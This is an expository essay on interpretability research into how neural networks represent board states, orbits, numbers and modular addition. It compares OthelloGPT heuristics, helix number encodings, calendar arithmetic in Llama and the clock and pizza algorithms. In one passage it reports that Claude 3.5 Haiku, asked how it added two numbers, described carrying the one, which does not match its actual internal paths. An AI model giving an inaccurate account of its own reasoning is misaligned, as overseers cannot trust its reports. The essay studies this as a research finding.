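A model trained on the board game Othello provides evidence for patchworks that does not depend on waves. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The model, OthelloGPT, is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights. It receives only a list of moves and predicts the next legal one.

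*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that after training on random Othello games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02% on unseen games, which rules out memorized game transcripts as the explanation. Later work found that linear probes can read the state of each square from the network's activations, and that editing this internal board changes the predicted moves to match.

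*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes one rule that the network uses in its first two layers to compute the board. If a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers have to correct the error. The network's internal board often changes back and forth between layers, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up.

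To study how the model gets from the board to legal moves, the researchers counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these arrangements for a single square almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Detectors of this quality in three layers covered 75.2% of all arrangements, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%.

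Removing a detector in layers 3–6 lowered the probability of its own square by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by only 0.03%. One would expect such local damage from a patchwork, but the small effect also suggests that much of the computation happens elsewhere. The researchers do not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

A reader's comment under the report compares the detectors to a compiled program. A few nested loops can check which moves are legal, but a processor running them performs only a long series of local checks, and a transformer has to perform such checks in parallel. The rules may amount to one algorithm if a short description generates them all, and the legal arrangements follow from one short rule of the game. A later analysis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes the flipping of discs with rules that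 share one general form, each specifying a number of discs to flip in a given direction before a given square.

However, the short description is of little use to the network if it has to learn and store each detector separately. A gap in the training data could then leave one square without a working rule, even though the same rule works on other squares. The faulty A4 rule is also not an instance of any correct general rule, so this part of the network is harder to describe as a compact algorithm.

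*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether sequence models trained on Othello use the state of the board when they learn a new task. The researchers gave every board position a random label, trained the models on a few examples and checked whether they predicted the same label for different move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Prior training improved the score for the other architectures they tested.

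The models tended to group together boards that allow the same legal moves. A model trained to output the board often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the right set of legal moves. Predicting legal moves does not require a more accurate board.

### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa and colleagues found a more striking gap between prediction and understanding in planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the positions of the planets and sun in a different solar system. Its predictions for unseen systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

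Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict these forces in our solar system, using 1% of the true values, but it predicted them poorly. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems and searched for the equation that best fit its predictions in five separate samples. The search returned five different equations, none of them Newton's. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law every time.

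Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. Their result is good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could reuse, but the five equations may not correspond to five mechanisms inside it. An equation search always returns an equation, and when the network's predictions are poor, the search may fit their errors differently in each sample. The researchers tested the network's behaviour after further training and did not trace a circuit.

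A network could also predict orbits with a compact rule that does not involve force. Kepler described planetary paths as ellipses long before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to this study, reports that transformers learn such a geometric model when they use a long stretch of past positions, and a force-based model when they are restricted to a short stretch. The training of these networks was modified to encourage smooth and continuous representations, so they do not show what the original network had learned. They do show that a network can fail a test for Newton's law and still have some other unified model of orbits.

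### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network may behave perfectly on every input and still have a fragmented mechanism. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel shows its entire behaviour. Each neuron's activations across the pixels can also be shown as a picture.

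The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers converted it into a standard layered form. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' outputs look identical.

Inside the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and the neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye while the rest still looks like a skull. The trained network has many more distinct pictures, and none is symmetric until the output. Changing any of its weights distorts the image without a recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation, meaning that the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms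 that interfere with each other. They found the same contrast with two other images. Changes along random directions in the space of weights also gave similar results, so the disorder is unlikely to come from looking at the wrong neurons.

This is strong evidence that networks can behave the same way but work differently inside, but weaker evidence about what gradient descent normally produces. The trained network saw every pixel, so it never had to use one half of the skull to predict the other. The modular addition networks were tested on pairs they had not seen, and needed regularization to answer them. Gradient descent may not be the cause either, because in an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the evolutionary method behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when it had to match a fixed target image. They suggest that optimizing directly for one target may matter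 more than the choice of method, and leave open whether training on many skulls would lead a network to represent symmetry once.

Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to language models, but they rely partly on the arithmetic and Othello results, so that part of their case is not independent support. They also report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was asked two addition questions three times each. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers every time, but always gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as clear evidence that it used different algorithms for the two questions. Naganna and colleagues' results suggest that the same mechanism could have produced both answers, since many of the Llama models' failures in one format involved the same neurons in a different state. Inconsistent answers alone cannot show that a model uses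 separate mechanisms.

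## Number representations and addition in language models

Whether the neurons that do arithmetic in a language model are separate rules or parts of one formula depends partly on how the model represents numbers. If every number had its own unrelated vector, a neuron for numbers ending in 6 would have to learn each of them separately, but if numbers lie on a regular curve, the neuron can cover them all by responding to one direction in activation space. This makes addition the strongest case for Beckmann and Queloz's view that compact structure and narrow rules coexist, since one short formula could describe how the model represents numbers while many imprecise neurons do the adding. However, a model that represents numbers on a circle does not necessarily add by moving around it.

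### Numbers on a helix

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that language models add using Fourier features, the sines and cosines that also appear in the modular addition networks. In their account, the MLP layers mainly use low frequencies to estimate the answer's size, while the attention layers mainly use high frequencies to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is even.

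Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole representation of a number. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of their detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, whose simple MLPs make individual neurons easier to interpret.

They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. It had strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the direction of greatest variation also grew roughly in proportion to the number. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

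h(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)].

The four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted by regression, maps the nine quantities into the residual stream. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, in which a point circles while moving along a line. With four, the point goes around four circles at different speeds. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

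On such a helix, a model could add 36 and 59 by adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Summed angle | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100. As in the modular addition networks, the other periods rule out nearby wrong answers, and the line separates 95 from 195.

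To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on an addition problem with a first number other than a. They replaced the vector at that number's position with the vector their helix formula gives for a, then measured how much the logit of a + b rose. At the best layer, the model's own vector for a raised the logit by 8.34 on average, and the helix vector raised it by 7.21. The nine strongest principal components, a standard baseline with as many dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix directions hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole vector.

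These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses numbers in this format when it adds, but the formula does not fully describe how the model represents numbers. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5 without remainder, the helix did worse than the principal components.

### How much of the clock has been found

Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that the models then add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copies the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into logits. The researchers support this sequence by patching in fitted helices. At some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b restored the right answer better than 27 principal components did.

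The researchers also found that the model could still complete 80% of the prompts when they kept 1% of its neurons and set the rest to their averages. When they replaced the inputs to the kept neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model retained about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. This is close to replacing the neurons with a formula, a test that the bag-of-heuristics study lacked. However, each neuron had 27 fitted coefficients of its own, so the result shows that neurons respond to waves but not that a few shared terms describe them all.

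Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the decisive step of the clock algorithm in the model, the multiplication of sines and cosines of a by those of b. They infer the algorithm from the helix for a + b. But a model that looked up every sum in a table and expressed the answer in its usual format for numbers would also have a helix for 95 after reading 36 + 59. The interventions therefore establish the format of the inputs and the result, but the operation between them is still a conjecture.

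The researchers acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods a model combines. They also report that the helix for a + b has a weaker causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate model they tested, and suggest that this is because it uses a different type of MLP.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a large set of artificial units, called features, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs, which makes it easier to interpret than a neuron. The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer.

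The computation splits into two paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for the last digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

To test the paths, the researchers reversed individual features, setting each to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the feature for the last digit 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the feature for the last digit 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The results therefore support the separation between the paths better than they support any exact account of how the model handles the digits.

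The last-digit path works like a memorized table of one-digit sums, and there is a mathematical reason for this. A simple unit, which adds one contribution from each number and becomes active when the total is above zero, cannot detect only sums of 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same four contributions. A network of these units therefore needs an intermediate stage in which each unit covers certain combinations of inputs, and later units can merge their outputs into a general detector. Narrow rules may thus be a necessary part of a general procedure.

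The feature for the digits 6 and 9 was also active in text without explicit arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two nines, the prediction changed to 1998. This is the kind of reuse one would expect from a compact algorithm, even though the reused part is one entry of a table. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, which matches neither path.

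The Anthropic researchers consider their two paths broadly compatible with the helix, as less and more precise versions of the same calculation. But some important features, such as one for answers that begin with 95, are hard to describe with a few waves. The features also only approximate the model's MLP outputs, with an average error of about 22%, and another training method might have divided the computation differently.

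### Periodic spikes without usable remainders

Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a helix because they saw peaks in a Fourier transform, but such peaks are weak evidence by themselves. *Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained language model the researchers examined, including models that are not transformers. Classical word vectors have the same peaks, and so does a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

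The researchers then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding, and scored them from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect accuracy). The models had about 300 million weights and had trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Probes on the transformer scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 for remainders modulo 10, so they got the last digit right about 87% of the time. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, stayed at chance for every modulus, although its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. Probes on the token counts also stayed at chance.

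A theorem in the same study explains how this can happen. If the embeddings have no power at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, …, 9/10, then the average embedding is the same for every last digit, and no linear probe can read the last digit better than chance. A linear probe therefore needs some power at these frequencies, but no amount guarantees that one can do more than marginally better than chance.

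This is because the power depends on how far apart the averages of the ten groups lie, not on the spread within each group. Write a number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and give it the one-dimensional embedding Ar + Bm. The total power at the nine frequencies depends only on A. With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. With A = 1 and B = 10, the power is the same but the embedding is n. A linear probe can only cut this number line into ten stretches, so it does barely better than guessing.

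The researchers changed the training text in several ways to find out what makes remainders readable. The peaks survived every change, while the transformer's score for the last digit varied widely:

| Change to the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in a sequence | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in a sequence | 45.0 |
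| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The words around a number and the other numbers nearby both seem to contribute. Architecture also matters, since adding residual connections to the LSTM made remainders readable. The effect of the optimizer, the method that turns errors into weight updates, depended on the architecture. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, but AdamW worked slightly better for Mamba-2, a recurrent network.

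In transformers trained only on addition, the tokenizer determined whether the probes could read remainders. The probes became nearly perfect for moduli 2, 5 and 10 when numbers could span several tokens, but stayed near chance when each number and answer fit in a single token. The periods also depended on the base in which numbers were written. Training in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training in base 16 made none readable.

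This is a serious objection to studies that infer an algorithm from a spectrum. It is weaker against the modular addition results and the helix, because in both the researchers also intervened on the waves. Even when a remainder can be read from a model, the model may not use it to produce a given answer, as questions about the calendar show.

### Six months after August

Earlier research found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year on circles. A model could naturally find the month six months after August by moving halfway around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this, using questions about months, weekdays and hours with offsets of up to two full cycles.

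| Task | Offsets of at most one cycle | All offsets | Answer within the same cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

These accuracies are already evidence against the circle explanation. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other, but the model made most of its errors on questions that cross a boundary like this one.

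To locate the calculation, the researchers searched for small subspaces of the residual stream that hold the starting month, the offset and the answer. They trained each subspace so that copying its contents from one run to another would change the answer in the expected way. Before the MLP in layer 18, copying the month or the offset worked in over 95% of cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer worked almost every time, so the model apparently combines the month and offset in that MLP. Yet the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months at the last position until layers 22–25. The circle was present at the word "August" throughout, but the calculation did not seem to use it.

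Transfer between tasks is a stricter test, because a subspace trained to produce an effect is weaker evidence than one found independently. The researchers copied the model's representation of the answer to "6 + 8 =" into questions about months. If the model answers these questions with ordinary addition, it should convert the 14 into February. On month questions, this worked about as often as the model answers normal questions correctly, and it worked in at least 40% of cases on each of the three tasks.

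They also copied in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into unrelated addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum (14 in this example) or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but copying them produced different numbers, so the intervention transferred more than the month. When the model had answered the month question incorrectly, copying from that question still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

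The circles that do matter have the periods of base-ten arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10. The researchers trained probes on addition problems to find waves with these periods, then used the probes to change the model's representation of the sum in calendar questions. The answers shifted to the matching month, day or hour. The researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size to get this effect, which suggests that other components also carry information about the sum.

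In layer 18, the researchers found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, whose outputs lie largely in the subspace for the sum. The neurons important for calendar questions all belong to this group, except for one that the researchers set aside. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers instead kept these neurons and set all others in that layer's MLP to zero, accuracy was 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

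The study covers one model and three cycles, and all its questions require counting forwards. The researchers also did not investigate how the model turns 14 into February.

### Where the two descriptions meet

The 28 neurons show how a rule and a formula can describe the same component. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies a gate by an up activation. For questions about hours, one neuron's gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up activation is strong when the offset has a remainder of 1 after division by five. By itself, this neuron looks like one entry in a table of remainders, but the outputs of all the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector whose direction gives the remainder of the sum.

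The small number of neurons is evidence for the formula over the table. A table of last digits has one hundred entries, and these 28 neurons cover six different periods, so there are too few for one neuron per entry. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 also perform a step that resembles the missing multiplication in the clock algorithm. They respond to one input through the gate and to the other through the up activation, then multiply the results. For plain addition, however, all 28 respond to both numbers through both the gate and the up activation, and nobody has yet shown that their weights implement the trigonometric identities.

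The conversion from sums to months looks more like a patchwork. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports perfect accuracy for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for larger sums. A procedure that subtracts 12 until the result is at most 12 would not necessarily become less accurate as sums grow, but learned associations between particular sums and months probably would, since large sums are rare in ordinary text. If the model does rely on such associations, it answers a single calendar question with both a compact adder and a collection of narrow rules.

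These findings resolve much of the disagreement about addition, because a neuron that prefers certain remainders can be both a heuristic and one term of a wave. They do not show that language models add with a compact algorithm in the full sense. The formula fits only part of the behaviour, the adder performs poorly on large numbers, and the features for answers with particular leading digits have no obvious place in the formula.

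### Parity in multiplication errors

If a model tracks size and remainders separately, it should sometimes get one of them wrong and the rest right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked for such patterns in the errors of five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% of the problems right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% for random errors.

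This fits a model that estimates the product's size and computes some remainders more reliably than others, but it does not show which ones. Whether a number is even depends only on its last digit, so the product's parity cannot explain the pattern in the tens. Its remainder modulo 4 could, because among numbers ending in 6, for example, only those with an odd tens digit are multiples of 4. Alternatively, Qwen may track the parity of each digit separately, since it processes numbers one digit at a time. The researchers tested only behaviour, which cannot distinguish a wave with the right period from a set of separate rules, because both would produce the same errors.

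The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68–70%, and absent in Gemma and Llama. Its absence in Llama is hard to reconcile with a general account, because two of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B separate odd sums from even ones. But Bolton and colleagues used a smaller Llama model, which solved only 25% of the problems and may have been close to guessing on the harder ones.

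## Clock, pizza and whether one task has one algorithm

Networks that learn modular addition are small enough that researchers can compare hundreds of them in detail, so they are a good test of whether networks that solve the same task use the same algorithm. If they do, an explanation of one network should apply to the others. Otherwise, researchers would have to analyse every network separately, and a large model might contain several unrelated procedures for a single task.

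Zhong and colleagues raised the question in 2023 by training two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal attention, while the other gave every position the same constant attention weight, so its attention heads could add information but not multiply it. Both versions learned to answer every pair correctly, and both arranged the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention used a different algorithm, called the pizza algorithm, to compute the answer from the circles.

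### Adding points instead of angles

Where the clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of two points to add their angles, the pizza algorithm simply adds the points as vectors. At a single frequency, with the number x at the angle wx, the sum of the points for a and b is

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The vector on the right points at the angle w(a+b)/2, half the angle the network needs. The factor in front of it depends on how far apart a and b are. It determines the length of the sum and, when negative, makes the sum point the opposite way. For any one answer, all the sums therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

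The network still has to double the half-angle. Doubling also makes the two ends of the line equivalent, because a half turn becomes a full turn. Neurons that set negative values to zero can do this approximately. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and for any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Replacing t with t − 45° makes the same expression approximate sin 2t. This suggests how simple neurons can produce the products of sines and cosines that the original study of modular addition found but could not explain from the weights.

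The last step is the same as in the clock algorithm, so the logits differ only by one factor:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. The number 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. Their points add up to (−1.5, −0.87), which lies in the direction 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The approximation with absolute values gives 62.6°, still much closer to 2 than to 3, which sits at 90°. The extra factor is |cos 30°| = 0.87, so the pizza logits are slightly smaller than the clock logits but rank the candidates in the same order.

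### Pairs that cancel

The pizza algorithm fails for 8 + 2. These numbers sit at 240° and 60°, directly opposite each other, so their points add up to zero. The factor is |cos 90°| = 0, so every candidate gets the same logit. The clock algorithm still works for this pair because it adds the angles and does not depend on the length of the sum.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and when a pair is nearly opposite at one frequency, other frequencies can compensate. For example, two numbers that are 29 apart are almost opposite at frequency 1, where the factor is only 0.03, but almost next to each other at frequency 2, where it is 0.999.

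On the 12-hour clock, changing the frequency isn't enough. The numbers 8 and 2 stay opposite at every odd frequency. At even frequencies they coincide, but so do the candidates 10 and 4, and the network can't tell which is right. Zhong and colleagues found an additional kind of circle that could break the tie. It places the inputs at double their usual angles but leaves the candidates where they were, and its logits are

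−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 8 + 2, the first factor is −cos 180° = 1, so 10 scores 1 and 4 scores −1. When the two inputs are equal, the sign is reversed and the circle lowers the right answer's score, so it is useful only alongside an ordinary pizza. Removing these extra circles from the fully trained network reduced its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In another network, after 600 epochs of training, removing one such circle reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The researchers suggest that the extra circles help early in training and that weight decay later prunes them.

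Each circle in a pizza network is thus an imperfect adder. When the researchers reduced the trained network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of the pairs right, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b. The whole network is accurate because it adds up the logits from several circles. This is a little like a patchwork, since some circles make up for the failures of others, but the circles are a few copies of one procedure that differ only in frequency.

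### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the responses should generally differ.

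For the second measure, distance irrelevance, the researchers computed how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged the result over all differences, and divided it by the variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as in the pizza formula, and a value near 1 means that the difference hardly matters.

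| Measure | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The logits are consistent with this classification. When the researchers isolated each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

The researchers then trained many networks with varying mixes of normal and constant attention weights. In networks of a fixed width, the clock algorithm dominated when the share of normal attention was high and the pizza algorithm when it was low, with a fairly sharp boundary. In wider networks, the clock needed a larger share of normal attention. The researchers attribute this to the MLP, which provides the absolute values for the pizza, gaining more from extra width than attention, which provides the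 multiplication for the clock. At a width of 1,024, they found a pizza network even with fully normal attention, after several attempts.

Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using the clock on one circle and the pizza on another. A network with normal attention also showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that met a strict criterion for circles, compared with 6–12% of networks with two to four layers.

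Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks do not reliably rediscover one familiar algorithm, even for a task this simple. Knowing the task and the training data may therefore not be enough to predict which compact algorithm a network will learn. The finding does not support the patchwork view, though, because clock and pizza are both compact.

### Approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clock and pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a classical theorem that splits one modular sum into several smaller ones.

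For example, 12 = 3 × 4, so the remainders of a number modulo 3 and modulo 4 determine its value modulo 12. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, first take their remainders modulo 3, which are 2 and 0. These add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders modulo 4 are 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, which in modular arithmetic is a set of numbers with the same remainder.

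A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be factored into smaller numbers, so the theorem cannot split the sum. A wave can still approximate a remainder, though. At frequency 15, adding 4 to a number moves it 60 places around a circle of 59, which is one full turn plus one place. The nearest neighbours of 20 on this circle are 16 and 24, followed by 12 and 28. A set of numbers that lie close together like this is called an approximate coset. A neuron whose wave peaks at 20 responds most strongly to 20 and a little less to each further neighbour, so it approximates a rule for multiples of 4 that becomes less accurate farther from 20 on the circle.

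In the proposed algorithm, the neurons at each frequency promote an approximate coset that contains the answer. Only the right answer is at the centre of the coset for every frequency. The algorithm does not specify how the network combines a and b, so both clock and pizza can implement it.

McCracken and colleagues tested this account on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, at many learning rates and strengths of weight decay. They found that nearly all neurons in the first MLP layer receive the same kind of input, a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the networks still answered every pair correctly across a wide range of settings. In deeper transformers, the fits for later layers also required waves in a + b.

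They also offer an explanation for the odd curves that Zhong and colleagues had seen in place of circles. Plotting two components of the embeddings against each other produces a circle if they have the same frequency and one of these curves if their frequencies differ. This accounts for the plots but not for all the networks that failed the earlier criterion, because that criterion tested each component separately and would have accepted a network with one clean wave per component.

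### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a given margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. They assume that the network's m frequencies are random and have equal weight. The right answer then scores m, and a wrong answer becomes exponentially less likely to score close to m as m grows.

Let n be the modulus, δ the required margin as a fraction of the top score, and ρ the required probability that every wrong answer falls short by at least that margin. Their bound is

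m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 and the denominator is 2.45, which gives m > 3.9. Four frequencies should therefore give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the right one. This is close to the three to five frequencies in the original modular addition networks, which used this modulus, but the result depends heavily on the choice of ρ and δ:

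| Required probability ρ | Required margin δ | Frequencies needed for n = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | More than 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | More than 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | More than 11.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | More than 16.8 |

The researchers call their derivation a heuristic and say they don't know which values of ρ and δ best match real networks. The derivation also uses several approximations, the last of which lowers the calculated chance of success with four frequencies from 89% to 50%. The bound is therefore more useful for predicting how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus than for predicting the number in a particular network.

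Experiments supported the prediction of logarithmic growth. The researchers trained networks without attention on moduli up to 4,999 and transformers on moduli up to 4,013, and logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies in both. Whether the modulus was prime made little difference.

One-layer networks without attention or a trainable embedding table did not follow this pattern. They learn every available frequency, 29 for modulus 59. Adding an embedding table or a second layer sharply reduces the number, and earlier studies of networks with embedding tables had found only three to seven. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number drops. The bound shows that a few frequencies can be enough, but more could give a network an even larger margin, so the bound does not explain why training stops at a few.

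### The shape of the first layer

The clock and pizza algorithms would give the MLP different inputs. In a pure clock, attention has already added the angles, so all pairs with the same sum are represented by the same point on a circle. In a pizza, the MLP receives the sum of the two points, and these sums fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, tested for this difference by studying all the neurons with the same frequency together.

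Each neuron's input is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b give the largest input. The phases provably determine the overall shape of the group's activations. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the activations depend only on the vector sum of the two points and form a disc. If the phases vary independently, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which preserves both angles separately. Neurons of this kind cannot form the clock's circle, because each one only adds a function of a to a function of b.

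The network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a clock shared features with the pizza network. In the group of neurons the researchers examined, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance and the activations formed a disc. The neurons were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle, which the earlier study had treated as typical of the pizza.

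The same pattern appeared across hundreds of one-layer networks. Most neurons had nearly equal phases in transformers with normal attention and in those with constant attention. The phase distributions of the two types differed by only 0.02–0.03 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of summed differed from both by about 0.2, and their activations formed a torus. In deeper networks, the later layers turned the initial shape into a circle.

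Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice, which their evidence doesn't quite support. Gradient symmetry still separated the two types of transformer clearly, with a distance of 0.78. They also found that some first-layer neurons in transformers with normal attention respond to a wave in a + b, as the clock requires. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their clock network to a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. This is hard to explain if the network is simply a pizza, although a few clock-like neurons might have an outsized effect on its answers.

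The results show that clock and pizza networks are much more alike than you would expect from their names. They seem to lie on a continuum rather than use two separate algorithms, with the MLP doing most of the multiplication in nearly all of them and attention doing some of it in certain networks.

### One algorithm or one description

Whether the unification is a discovery depends partly on what would count as evidence against it. McCracken and colleagues present a theorem that first-layer neurons respond only to approximate cosets, but they note that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies it. The finding that neurons compute waves could have turned out false, but the theorem only gives that finding a name and adds no further prediction.

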